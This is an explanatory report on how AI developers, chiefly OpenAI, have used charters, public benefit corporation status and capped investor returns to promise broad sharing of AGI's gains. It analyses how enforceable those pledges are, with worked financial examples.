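# Corporate structures and developer pledges meant to spread the gains from AGI

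## The promises made and the legal terms they use

Several companies that develop artificial intelligence have promised that everybody will gain from it. The best-known example is the mission of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In its charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Such systems could earn much of the income that people now earn by working, and that income would go to the systems' owners unless someone arranges otherwise.

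Leaders of other firms have voiced a similar aim. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) quotes Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who said it would be a failure if most of the value from AI went to a handful of companies on the American West Coast. It also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wants the benefits to reach as many people as possible. Some developers have tried to make this aim a firmer commitment, for instance by limiting what investors can earn or by promising to donate future profits. OpenAI has used more than one of these measures and has already replaced its limit on investors' returns.

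### Access, money and a say

"Benefit" can mean at least three things here. People might get free or affordable access to the technology, a share of the money it makes, or a say in how companies build and use it. OpenAI called for all three in its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, writing that it wanted "the benefits of, access to, and governance of AGI" to be widely and fairly shared.

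Seger and colleagues divide the subject slightly differently, separating helping to build AI from using it. Their main point is that these goals can conflict. For example, only a fairly small group of pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from using an AI tool for discovering drugs, while a malicious user could use it to find new toxins. If the public had a say, it might well vote to restrict access, and the resulting medicines could still reach everyone who needed them. A developer can therefore withhold a model without breaking a promise of broad benefit, and offering a free chatbot may not be enough to keep that promise.

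Broad access can also conflict with revenue. On 3 December 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that revenue would now be the company's most important business metric. According to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*, Brockman wrote that OpenAI would sometimes build for customers who can pay before it could bring a capability to everyone. If the same spending would win more weekly users in one region but more future revenue in another, staff should favor the revenue. ChatGPT will keep its free version, which most of its more than 1.2 billion weekly users are on. Brockman argues that revenue pays for the research and computing power that make new capabilities cheaper for everybody later. That is plausible, but the company would still decide how long people who can't pay must wait for those capabilities.

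OpenAI's early promise was about money, but its emphasis has since shifted. When OpenAI (2019) first took in investors, it expected success to generate orders of magnitude more value than it would owe them and its employees, and it assigned the surplus to its nonprofit. In a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published in May of that year, chief executive Sam Altman described the service people were already getting from ChatGPT as one of the most direct fulfillments of the mission imaginable, which implies that the company fulfills its mission at least partly by supplying its product.

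OpenAI's promises still include a share in the economic gains. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) lists "universal prosperity" among the company's aims, but suggests that governments may need to consider new economic models to achieve it. Altman also wants key decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes, not by AI labs alone, but does not name a process. Six weeks later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) set the goal of giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI. They also wrote that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" in the prosperity, which is a weaker commitment than promising everyone a share.

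Seger and colleagues describe three ways to distribute the money: charitable giving, taxes and public payments, and contracts that commit a company in advance to donate part of any enormous profit. They warn that charitable giving can be inconsistent. A government can tax every firm in its jurisdiction without the firm's consent, while gifts and contracts depend on what a company has agreed to and in what legal form.

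### The legal and financial terms

A nonprofit is an organization without owners. It can earn money, pay salaries and control a business, but it cannot distribute its profits to private individuals, and it has to spend what it has on the purpose in its founding documents. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, aiming to build value "for everyone rather than shareholders" (OpenAI, 2015). Its backers committed $1 billion in donations. Donors get no financial return, so it is hard to raise very large sums from them. By 2019 OpenAI had decided it would need to invest billions in computing and staff.

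OpenAI chose a limited partnership, a business with two kinds of partner. The general partner runs the business. The limited partners put in money or work and receive part of the returns, but they do not manage the business and ordinarily can lose no more than they put in. Its nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners.

Most large companies issue shares, also called stock or equity. A share is a slice of ownership that usually carries a vote and a claim on the company's value. The directors of an ordinary corporation work chiefly for its shareholders. In a public benefit corporation, or PBC, they must also weigh a public purpose written into the company's founding documents. The AI developer Anthropic and the clothing company Patagonia are both PBCs. OpenAI writes in *Our structure* that its own PBC must advance its mission and consider the interests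 of all stakeholders.

A company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. It is an estimate of what the whole company would sell for, based on what some investors paid for a small part of it, rather than cash that anyone holds. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion after it raised $122 billion in March 2026. Late in 2026, OpenAI had collected only $11 billion of the $20 billion it was seeking at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (NTV, 2026), a Turkish news report that relays figures from The Information.

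The March figures also illustrate dilution. When a company creates and sells new shares, existing shareholders own a smaller fraction of it. If the $852 billion includes the new money, as such figures normally do, the new investors got about 14 percent of OpenAI (122 divided by 852). Someone who held 10 percent beforehand would hold about 8.6 percent afterward. The stake would still be worth about $73 billion that day, since 10 percent of $730 billion is about the same as 8.6 percent of $852 billion. But the holder would get 8.6 cents of every further dollar the company gains in value, instead of 10 cents. A charity that depends on its shares in a fast-growing company is diluted in the same way unless it buys more shares or has a right to receive them.

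The last term is fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit or for a stated purpose. A trustee who looks after a child's inheritance owes this duty to the child. OpenAI wrote in its charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The 2019 partnership gave that idea some contractual force, because investors and employees signed agreements that the charter came first, even if they lost their whole financial stake. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* starts its argument from this ranking of mission over commerce. In May 2025, OpenAI described a PBC as having a duty to consider the mission alongside shareholders' interests. That duty appears weaker than one that puts the mission first, though how much weaker depends on who appoints the directors and what else they have signed.

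Promises to humanity are also hard to enforce in practice, because humanity has no guardian who can take a bad trustee to court, as a child's guardian can. In the United States that role falls largely to state attorneys general. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which protested OpenAI's restructuring, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to take it on.

### OpenAI's forms since 2015

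OpenAI has changed its legal form twice and come close to a more drastic change.

- December 2015: OpenAI starts as a nonprofit, with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs.
- March 2019: The nonprofit sets up OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" partnership under its control, in which investors and employees can receive returns only up to a fixed limit.
- December 2024: The board publishes a plan to separate the business from the nonprofit's control. The for-profit side would become a PBC and run OpenAI's operations. Critics, in Not For Private Gain's *November update*, describe what would have remained as an entirely separate nonprofit doing philanthropic work.
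- May 2025: After talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI reverses that part of the plan, and the nonprofit keeps control. The move to a PBC with ordinary shares goes ahead.
- 28 October 2025: OpenAI completes its recapitalization, the exchange of capped interests for ordinary shares. The business becomes OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit becomes the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors and starts with 26 percent of the shares.
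- December 2026: OpenAI is still a private company. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June and plans to list in 2027, but it has set no date.

OpenAI restructured mainly to raise money. In December 2024 it said that investors wanted to back it but needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" (quoted in The News International, *OpenAI announces restructuring plan to create public benefit corporation, raise capital*). In May 2025 Altman added that the capped-profit structure had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many. On the day the recapitalization closed, the board's chair, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit also benefited because it now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives.

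An initial public offering (IPO) would let the public buy OpenAI's shares and oblige the company to publish its accounts. PBCs can go public, as Anthropic did in November 2026, raising a record $81 billion. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reports that Altman in September ruled out a 2026 listing, calling it ill-advised given public alarm about AI safety. Garfinkle also reports that investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI, compared with the $1 billion that donors committed in 2015. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*, describes a memo in which Brockman warned staff that a public company faces "increasing scrutiny on our business metrics" and asked them to resist any pressures that get in the way of the mission.

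### Four questions to ask of a pledge

Mission statements, ownership stakes and donation pledges differ in form, but they can all be compared by asking who owes what to whom, what triggers the duty, who can enforce it, and who can change it.

Suppose a company called Northfold writes on its website, "When we achieve AGI, we will share 10 percent of our profits with humanity."

The pledge binds only Northfold, so its founders and shareholders can keep whatever they have made from the company. Northfold owes a share of its profit, and profit is easy to shrink. In a year with $40 billion of revenue and $38 billion of costs, it would give away $200 million. If it spent another $2 billion on research, it would give nothing. Real AI companies can be very large and still have no profit to share. OpenAI ended November 2026 with revenue running at about $50 billion a year, and it expects to burn through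 $45 billion in cash over 2026. Northfold would also choose who gets the money, because "humanity" can't be paid directly. It might even count free accounts on its own chatbot as the gift, giving people access instead of the money it promised.

The trigger for payment is also vague. Someone has to declare that AGI has arrived, and here the same directors who would have to pay would make that decision. Even OpenAI's definition leaves room to argue about which work counts as economically valuable and how to measure "most" of it. A date or a revenue figure would be far easier to check.

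Northfold's pledge looks nearly impossible to enforce. Customers could complain and employees could quit, but it is hard to see who would have a clear right to sue over a sentence on a website, which the company could delete at any time.

Northfold, a hypothetical developer, could sign a contract with a named charity that has its own independent board. From 2030, Northfold would owe the charity 5 percent of any revenue above $20 billion a year. The charity could sue for the money, and no term could change without its consent. In a year with $40 billion of revenue, Northfold would owe $1 billion, even if it made no profit and nobody thought it had built AGI.

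This pledge is much better for the people it is meant to benefit, but more dangerous for Northfold. The company would owe the $1 billion even in a year of heavy losses, and investors who read the contract would pay less for its shares or put their money into a competitor. So even a company that fully means what it promises has a reason to keep some room for revision. OpenAI has been open about wanting that room. In 2019 it wrote that it "may update our implementation as the world changes", and in April 2026 Altman repeated that the company must be ready to change its positions, while promising to be transparent about when, how and why its principles change. That is reasonable, given how badly most people, including OpenAI, have forecast this industry. But a company can use the same freedom to drop a promise simply because it has become expensive, and explaining the decision afterward does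 little for people who were expecting the money.

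## Charters and mission statements that promise benefits for all

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, when it was still purely a nonprofit. The charter is about a page long and has four principles: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation with other institutions. Clark (2018) attached the text to testimony given to Congress for OpenAI that month, and said it "governs how we as an organization approach our mission".

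### What the charter commits OpenAI to do

OpenAI begins its principle on benefits with two commitments. It will use "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" to ensure that AGI serves everyone, and it will avoid helping anyone to use AI of any kind in ways that damage humanity or "unduly concentrate power".

Both commitments are worded as duties, but they take effect at different times. The promise about deployment applies only once AGI exists and OpenAI has some influence over it. That may be soon, since Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition that opposed the restructuring. The commitment on harmful uses already applies to current AI such as ChatGPT, but OpenAI is left to judge when a use "unduly" concentrates power.

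OpenAI then declares that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. At the end of the principle, it says that it expects to need substantial resources and promises to make an effort, saying it will "always diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest" that could compromise broad benefit. Elsewhere in the charter, OpenAI says only that it will attempt to build AGI, and that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped somebody else build it.

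OpenAI's charter does not specify an amount, a date or a recipient. It does not mention profits or prices, and the word "distributed" appears only in a heading. If an AGI discovered a cure for Alzheimer's disease and OpenAI licensed the cure to drug companies at the full market price, OpenAI could plausibly argue that it had used AGI for the benefit of all.

Under the safety principle in its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to AGI first, and to start assisting it. The charter gives a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but includes nothing comparably precise about sharing benefits. OpenAI had no investors in 2018, so a formula for dividing profits would have looked odd. It produced one the following year, a cap on investors' returns, and put it in contracts instead of the charter.

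### The principles of 2026

OpenAI's charter seems not to have changed in 2026. Not For Private Gain found it still on the company's website in September, with the promise to assist a rival intact. But in April Altman published a second list of principles, *Our principles*, which does not mention the charter, and he did not explain how the two fit together.

Some of the new wording is at least as strong as the old. Altman writes that OpenAI "will resist" the technology's potential to consolidate power in the hands of the few, without the qualifier "unduly". But the language on sharing the gains is weaker. Altman expresses a wish, "We want a future where everyone can have an excellent life", and offers widely available AI and a great deal of new infrastructure to make it cheap as OpenAI's contribution. The new list has no equivalent of the fiduciary duty to humanity or the promise to assist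 a rival, though Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with other AGI projects on safety before going further.

Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principals*, concluded that OpenAI now cares less about AGI than about rolling out its technology widely. That seems roughly right as a description of OpenAI's emphasis, although Altman repeats the AGI mission word for word. By 30 November OpenAI had shifted its emphasis again. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the company says its "core belief" is that AI should maximize human empowerment and leave people in control.

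### How the mission's wording has moved

OpenAI stated its mission before it wrote its charter. Its founding announcement of December 2015 gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole. OpenAI had filed its certificate of incorporation a few days earlier, and a copy is attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's registry of charities. Under the certificate, the corporation's purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, which "will benefit the public", and it would seek to open-source that technology "when applicable". The certificate also dedicated the nonprofit's property irrevocably to these purposes and ruled out private gain, but it did not mention AGI or humanity.

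On its registration form, OpenAI wrote that it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". Its charter uses the phrase "benefit of all" but not the word "evenly", which sets a stricter standard. A world in which everyone gains a little and a few people gain trillions would satisfy the charter's phrase, but the gains would not be evenly distributed.

When OpenAI first took in investors in 2019, it expanded its mission statement to say that it would mainly try to build safe AGI itself and "share the benefits with the world". It has since gone back to the shorter wording, which does not mention sharing. By April 2025, the nonprofit's articles, as quoted in Not For Private Gain, gave its purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

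*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) tracks the separate series of mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings. The latest change got the most attention. *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* (Ebrahim) points out that the filing for 2024, made public in November 2025, dropped the word "safely". OpenAI had previously aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the first year after the recapitalization, lists this as OpenAI removing safety from its mission.

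When OpenAI dropped "safely" from the mission statement on its tax form, it brought the form into line with the mission it already had. The charter's mission sentence never contained the word, and neither did the phrase from the articles that critics were quoting months before the recapitalization. The new filing also dropped the phrase about financial return, which matters more to the question of who gets the money. OpenAI had used that phrase since its founding, but it had been hard to defend since 2019, when the company began promising returns to investors.

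OpenAI Group states its mission in Article III of its certificate of incorporation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set terms for the recapitalization, required this mission to be identical to the nonprofit's. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain knew of no amendment to the certificate.

### Which texts bind OpenAI

The documents differ a great deal in legal force. From strongest to weakest, they are roughly as follows.

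1. The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The OpenAI Foundation's directors must pursue the charitable purpose in it, and they cannot hand the Foundation's assets to private individuals. It does not limit what other shareholders earn from the company.
2. OpenAI Group's certificate. It binds the company's directors, who must weigh the mission against shareholders' interests, except in safety and security decisions, where only the mission counts. To change the mission, the company needs the Foundation's written approval, and the Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing.
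3. The California memorandum. This is a contract, and neither side can end it alone. It obliges the company to publish the charter and to report publicly, at least once a year, on its progress toward the mission.
4. The charter.
5. Altman's principles, policy pages and the descriptions on tax forms. OpenAI can rewrite these whenever it likes, although a false statement on a tax form could cause it other trouble.

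The agreements that investors signed before the recapitalization gave the charter more weight than it has now. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), for instance, opens with a warning that the duty to the mission and the charter's principles takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and that the company may never make one.

The one remaining commitment is a sentence in OpenAI Group's memorandum with the California Attorney General, which says the company will publish the charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". This requires the company to publish the charter, but whether "will use" also requires it to follow the principles is debatable. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) treats the sentence as a requirement to adopt the charter, and quotes a lawyer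 in the Delaware attorney general's office who called it "one of the key concessions that we got". But the coalition concedes that the charter's promise to assist a rival would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate, which it isn't.

The sentence may still have some force. California's attorney general relied on OpenAI's representations in agreeing not to object to the recapitalization, and could argue that OpenAI had made one of them false if it ignored the charter. OpenAI could probably also edit the charter. The memorandum lists the changes that need the Foundation's approval or advance notice to the state, and revising the charter is not among them.

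Tech Policy Press had urged OpenAI to define in its certificate what it means for AGI to benefit all of humanity. That would have put the definition in a public filing that is hard to amend. It would also have committed OpenAI to one theory of fair distribution before anyone knows what an AGI economy looks like, which is a reasonable worry, but OpenAI could have included a partial definition without adopting a complete theory.

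### What Delaware law asks of the directors

OpenAI Group is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so section 365 of the state's corporation law requires its directors to manage it "in a manner that balances" the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in its certificate. The statute does not specify how much weight each should get. Directors who are informed and have no personal stake in a decision satisfy this duty unless the decision is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

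Suppose OpenAI Group has $5 billion to spend and could either provide free access in low-income countries or build a data center that would earn more. The directors could lawfully choose either, or split the money in nearly any proportion, provided they had considered both properly. Members of the public who would have gained from the free access could not sue, because under the same section directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit.

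This discretion helps directors who want to put the mission first. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, gives the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. The offer was so far above advisers' valuation of the company that the directors of an ordinary corporation would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner. The directors of a PBC could have weighed that concern. But the law does much less to restrain directors who prefer the money.

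OpenAI's former partnership and the limited liability company that succeeded it could put the mission first by contract. In May 2025, *Not For Private Gain* warned that the directors of a public benefit corporation would have no duty to do so unless its certificate of incorporation created one. The final certificate creates that duty for safety and security. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of those words, but it would be odd if they covered decisions about prices, dividends or grants. The duty therefore probably doesn't extend to the sharing of gains, where shareholders and the public most obviously compete for the same money.

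### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic's public purpose is also broad. The company pledges in its filings to pursue the long-term benefit of humanity through the responsible development of advanced AI, according to Boston 25 News. Unlike OpenAI's mission, this purpose is mainly about how the company develops the technology, and it omits the word "all". "All of humanity" is arguably a stricter standard, because it suggests that each person, or at least each country, should gain, whereas humanity could benefit overall while many people lose. Neither company has accepted that reading in a binding document. Neither purpose includes a sum of money, and Anthropic's promises to give away stock are separate from its stated purpose.

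The prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times in 318 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). It also includes a disclaimer: "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". Companies include such warnings to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, so this one is not a sign of bad faith. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi was more critical of the prospectus as a whole, and thought Anthropic wanted credit for a big mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

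xAI, Musk's AI company, no longer has a purpose of this kind. It registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. State records that CNBC obtained and reported in August 2025 show that it had given up the status by 9 May 2024. It did so without a public announcement, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. SpaceX now owns xAI and listed its shares in June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

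A benefit corporation can generally drop the status if enough of its shareholders vote to amend its founding documents. A dominant owner can meet that requirement with little difficulty. Dropping the status would be harder for OpenAI Group, which cannot rewrite its public benefit article without the Foundation's consent. The nonprofit's control therefore protects the company's mission more than its legal form as a public benefit corporation does.

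### Four hard cases

OpenAI's charter does not forbid the company from charging the same subscription price everywhere, even if most people in poor countries can't afford it. The charter's commitment on deployment concerns AGI, and people can benefit from a technology they never use themselves. The company's directors could also defend the price as a reasonable balance. OpenAI says in its *Public policy agenda* that it is "committed to making our technology freely and safely accessible", which is closer to a promise about access, but a policy page is easy to change. OpenAI also notes there that more of its users earn under $100,000 a year than over it. This is weak evidence about access in poor countries, because the great majority of the world's workers earn less than that. The charter would matter more if OpenAI had built AGI and billions of people were getting nothing from it, directly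 or indirectly, because that would be very hard to reconcile with "the benefit of all".

Advertising in the free version of ChatGPT is an easier case. It began in February 2026, though Altman had earlier called advertising an undesirable last resort, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian news report. By December it was bringing in an annualized $3 billion, about 6 percent of OpenAI's revenue based on the figures in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. The charter's principles don't rule out advertising, which helps pay for free access. The commitment to minimize conflicts of interest might become relevant if advertisers started to influence ChatGPT's answers, but someone would still have to show that the conflict compromised broad benefit and that OpenAI had not been diligent about it.

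Selling a powerful model only to selected customers comes closest to what OpenAI's charter prohibits. The charter's words on concentrating power apply to present-day AI, so OpenAI could breach them now by giving a handful of firms or one government a decisive advantage. But the same sentence commits OpenAI to avoid enabling harm, which can be a good reason to restrict access. Anthropic defends its own limits this way. Its prospectus describes "trusted access programs" meant to block misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The reason for the restriction determines which rule OpenAI's directors must follow. If OpenAI withheld a model because it could help someone make a weapon, the safety rule would apply, and the directors could not consider profit. If it did so because a few customers would pay more for exclusivity, the ordinary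 balancing rule would apply, and the main objection based on the charter's text would rest on the word "unduly".

Finally, OpenAI Group could become very profitable and pay large dividends while the Foundation's grants stay small. This is hypothetical for now, because the company had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A PBC may pay dividends, and the charter does not limit them. OpenAI says all shareholders now hold the same type of stock and participate proportionally in its gains. With its original 26 percent stake, the Foundation would receive $2.6 billion of a $10 billion dividend, and other shareholders would receive $7.4 billion.

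The Foundation would then have to use its money for its charitable purpose, but neither its purpose clause nor the memorandum sets a minimum or a deadline for spending. Not For Private Gain already criticizes the planned grants as less than 1 percent of the value of the Foundation's stake. A foundation that saved nearly everything for decades might eventually breach its directors' duty to the mission, but the directors could reply that they were waiting for AGI, when the money might do more good.

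## The cap on investors' returns

From March 2019 until October 2025, OpenAI's contracts capped the profits each investor and employee could receive. The nonprofit held the residual claim, which is the right to whatever remains after everyone with a limited claim has been paid in full. Shareholders hold that claim in an ordinary company. At OpenAI, investors were roughly in the position of lenders who could earn an enormous but finite return, and a charity was in the position of the owner.

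### How the 2019 design worked

OpenAI negotiated a cap with each limited partner in advance. It announced a figure only for first-round investors, who could receive up to 100 times what they put in. OpenAI justified that figure by the risks ahead and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds. TechCrunch described the 100-fold cap as an incentive for investors willing to tolerate more risk.

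The first round was small by later standards. The venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and a fund tied to LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman each invested $50 million, and the University of Michigan invested $20 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *University of Michigan’s $20M OpenAI Bet Is Now Worth $2 Billion* (2026), which draws on documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that Vinod Khosla, who runs Khosla Ventures, recalled sending his investors an apology letter admitting that the bet looked foolhardy.

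An investor who put in $10 million with a 100-fold cap could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have earned $3 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. If it would have earned $400 million, the investor would keep all of it and the nonprofit would get nothing.

There was also an order of payment. Deal documents from January 2023 that Fortune (2023) saw, together with testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026, suggest roughly this sequence:

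1. The earliest investors get back the money they put in.
2. Microsoft receives 75 percent of OpenAI's profits until it has recovered its $13 billion. OpenAI would need about $17.3 billion of profit to complete this step.
3. Microsoft and the other investors receive further profits until each of them reaches its cap.
4. The nonprofit receives everything after that.

Fortune could not identify the earliest investors, or "first close partners". They were probably the first-round investors, since 24/7 Wall St. reports that the University of Michigan ranked ahead of Microsoft. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that on the 2023 terms, OpenAI would have had to make $275 billion to reach the last step. That total included $6.08 billion for the nonprofit, which had its own capped claim in return for intellectual property valued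 at $60.8 million.

None of these payments had a deadline. The 2023 agreement for Aestas, a company through which some people held interests in OpenAI, allowed OpenAI to reinvest all its cash flow in research without owing the holders anything. Holders could sell if the company consented, but the buyer ordinarily took over the seller's economic terms, so a sale would not have lifted the cap by itself.

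OpenAI also tried to prevent directors from approving payouts they would gain from. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at a time. Those with a stake could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including on any payout to investors and employees. This rule would seem to cover decisions to raise the caps too. OpenAI's announcement did not say whether indirect interests counted as a stake. Hoffman, for example, was on the board in 2019 while his charitable foundation was an investor.

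Microsoft's first $1 billion made up 85 percent of the partners' capital, which gave it an effective veto over changes to the company's structure and over distributions to partners, according to court documents that GeekWire reviewed. So the nonprofit could not rewrite the arrangement alone, but it could change a great deal with Microsoft's agreement. The public, which was supposed to benefit from the residual claim, was not a party to these contracts.

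### When a cap starts to matter

A cap has no effect until an investor's share of the profits exceeds it. Khosla Ventures invested $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, which bought about 5 percent of OpenAI. A 100-fold cap limited Khosla's return to $5 billion. The table assumes that nobody dilutes the stake and that OpenAI eventually pays out its full value.

| OpenAI's value | 5 percent of it | Khosla Ventures receives | The nonprofit receives from this stake |
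|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | nothing |
| $300 billion | $15 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $5 billion | $37.6 billion |

Without dilution, the cap would make no difference until OpenAI was worth more than $100 billion, 100 times its valuation at the time of the investment. Later investors diluted the early ones, which raised that threshold. If Khosla Ventures' 5 percent stake had shrunk to 1 percent, the cap would take effect at $500 billion. But at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, even a 0.6 percent stake would be worth more than the $5 billion limit. The first-round cap would very probably have reduced investors' returns by now if OpenAI had kept it.

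These are paper values, though, and the caps applied to money that OpenAI paid out. At the end of 2022 OpenAI was projecting a loss of more than $508 million for the year on costs of about $544.5 million, according to Fortune, which implies revenue of about $36 million. Its losses were much larger in 2026, after the caps had ended. The nonprofit therefore never received any above-cap profit while it was entitled to it.

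### Lower caps, then rising ones

Altman said in 2021 that the cap had fallen to single digits, apparently meaning the multiple for new investors. That fits OpenAI's 2019 forecast, but OpenAI did not publish the later caps. It had also declined to disclose Microsoft's cap when Microsoft first invested, as Kahn (2019) reported in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*. Many accounts treat 100 times as the limit for every investor, which overstates the cap for later investors.

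Lowering the cap as the risk falls makes sense. Suppose an investor thinks a company has a 10 percent chance of returning 60 times the investment and will otherwise return nothing. The average return is six times the investment. A cap of seven times would reduce that average to 0.7 times, so the investor would expect to lose money, while a cap of 100 times would change nothing. Suppose the company later matures and has an even chance of returning ten times a new investment or nothing. With a cap of seven times, the investor would still get back 3.5 times the investment on average.

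Altman explained the cap in an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power* (Klein, 2021). He was nervous about "the incentive for unlimited profit", especially for companies building very powerful general-purpose systems. He also said that a company with such a system would find the cap "somewhat trivial to hit". On this view, OpenAI designed the cap for the case in which AGI makes somebody extraordinarily rich, so it hardly matters that the cap has no effect on a moderately successful company.

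A later change weakened the cap in that case. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. After ten rises, a 100-fold cap would be about 619-fold (100 × 1.2¹⁰). The investor who put in $10 million could then receive up to $6.19 billion before the nonprofit got anything from that stake.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced or explained this rule, but the trial produced good evidence for it, at least for Microsoft. A Microsoft memo from January 2023 included a 20 percent annual increase from 2025, and Luciano-Adams reports a further adjustment for inflation. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as an expert for Musk, said the increases applied to investors generally.

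There is a reasonable case for some increase, because OpenAI could put off payment for decades, and $1 billion in 2045 is worth much less to an investor than $1 billion in 2025. But 20 percent a year is far more than investors need to offset inflation, and the nonprofit would have borne the cost. The next table shows how the $275 billion total from 2023 would grow if all of it increased by 20 percent a year and OpenAI paid nothing out. It leaves out inflation, new investors and the nonprofit's own capped claim.

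| Total OpenAI eventually pays out | Residual with the 2023 caps | Residual after six rises (2030) | Residual after ten rises (2034) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $225 billion | nothing | nothing |
| $1 trillion | $725 billion | $179 billion | nothing |
| $2 trillion | $1.73 trillion | $1.18 trillion | $297 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $4.18 trillion | $3.30 trillion |

The first rise alone would have added $55 billion to what investors could collect ahead of the nonprofit. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was a little more than $20 billion, according to GeekWire. As long as OpenAI paid investors less each year than the yearly increase, the nonprofit would have moved further from receiving its first dollar. The nonprofit's residual claim would still have been worth a fortune if OpenAI had quickly become several times more valuable than any company today.

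### Microsoft's $92 billion

In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo as the company was about to put another $10 billion into OpenAI. The memo gave a figure of $92 billion for the return on a total investment of $13 billion, or about seven times the money. Musk's lawyers questioned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about the memo on 11 May 2026. GeekWire and The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* call the figure a projection, while Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls it a goal.

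A cap is the most that a contract allows an investment to earn, while a projection is only an estimate of what it will earn. If the $92 billion was a projection, Microsoft might have been entitled to much more, and the nonprofit would have had to wait longer for its share.

The figure was almost certainly a cap. Fortune had seen it in the deal documents more than three years before the trial, and reported that all investors had caps and that Microsoft could make "as much as $92 billion". According to Luciano-Adams, its contractual name was a "target redemption amount", where redeeming an interest means paying it off. Other partners' target amounts matched the first-round cap of 100 times the sum invested. The University of Michigan's was $2 billion on its $20 million, according to The Next Web, and the nonprofit's was $6.08 billion on its $60.8 million.

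Investors' maximum returns add up to about $260 billion by a rough estimate, close to the $275 billion that OpenAI had to make before the nonprofit began receiving the residual. Microsoft could make up to $92 billion, and Fortune reported that venture capitalists buying employees' interests in 2023 could make up to $150 billion. If Microsoft's first $1 billion was 85 percent of the capital in 2019, everyone else had contributed about $176 million, which could return $17.6 billion at 100 times.

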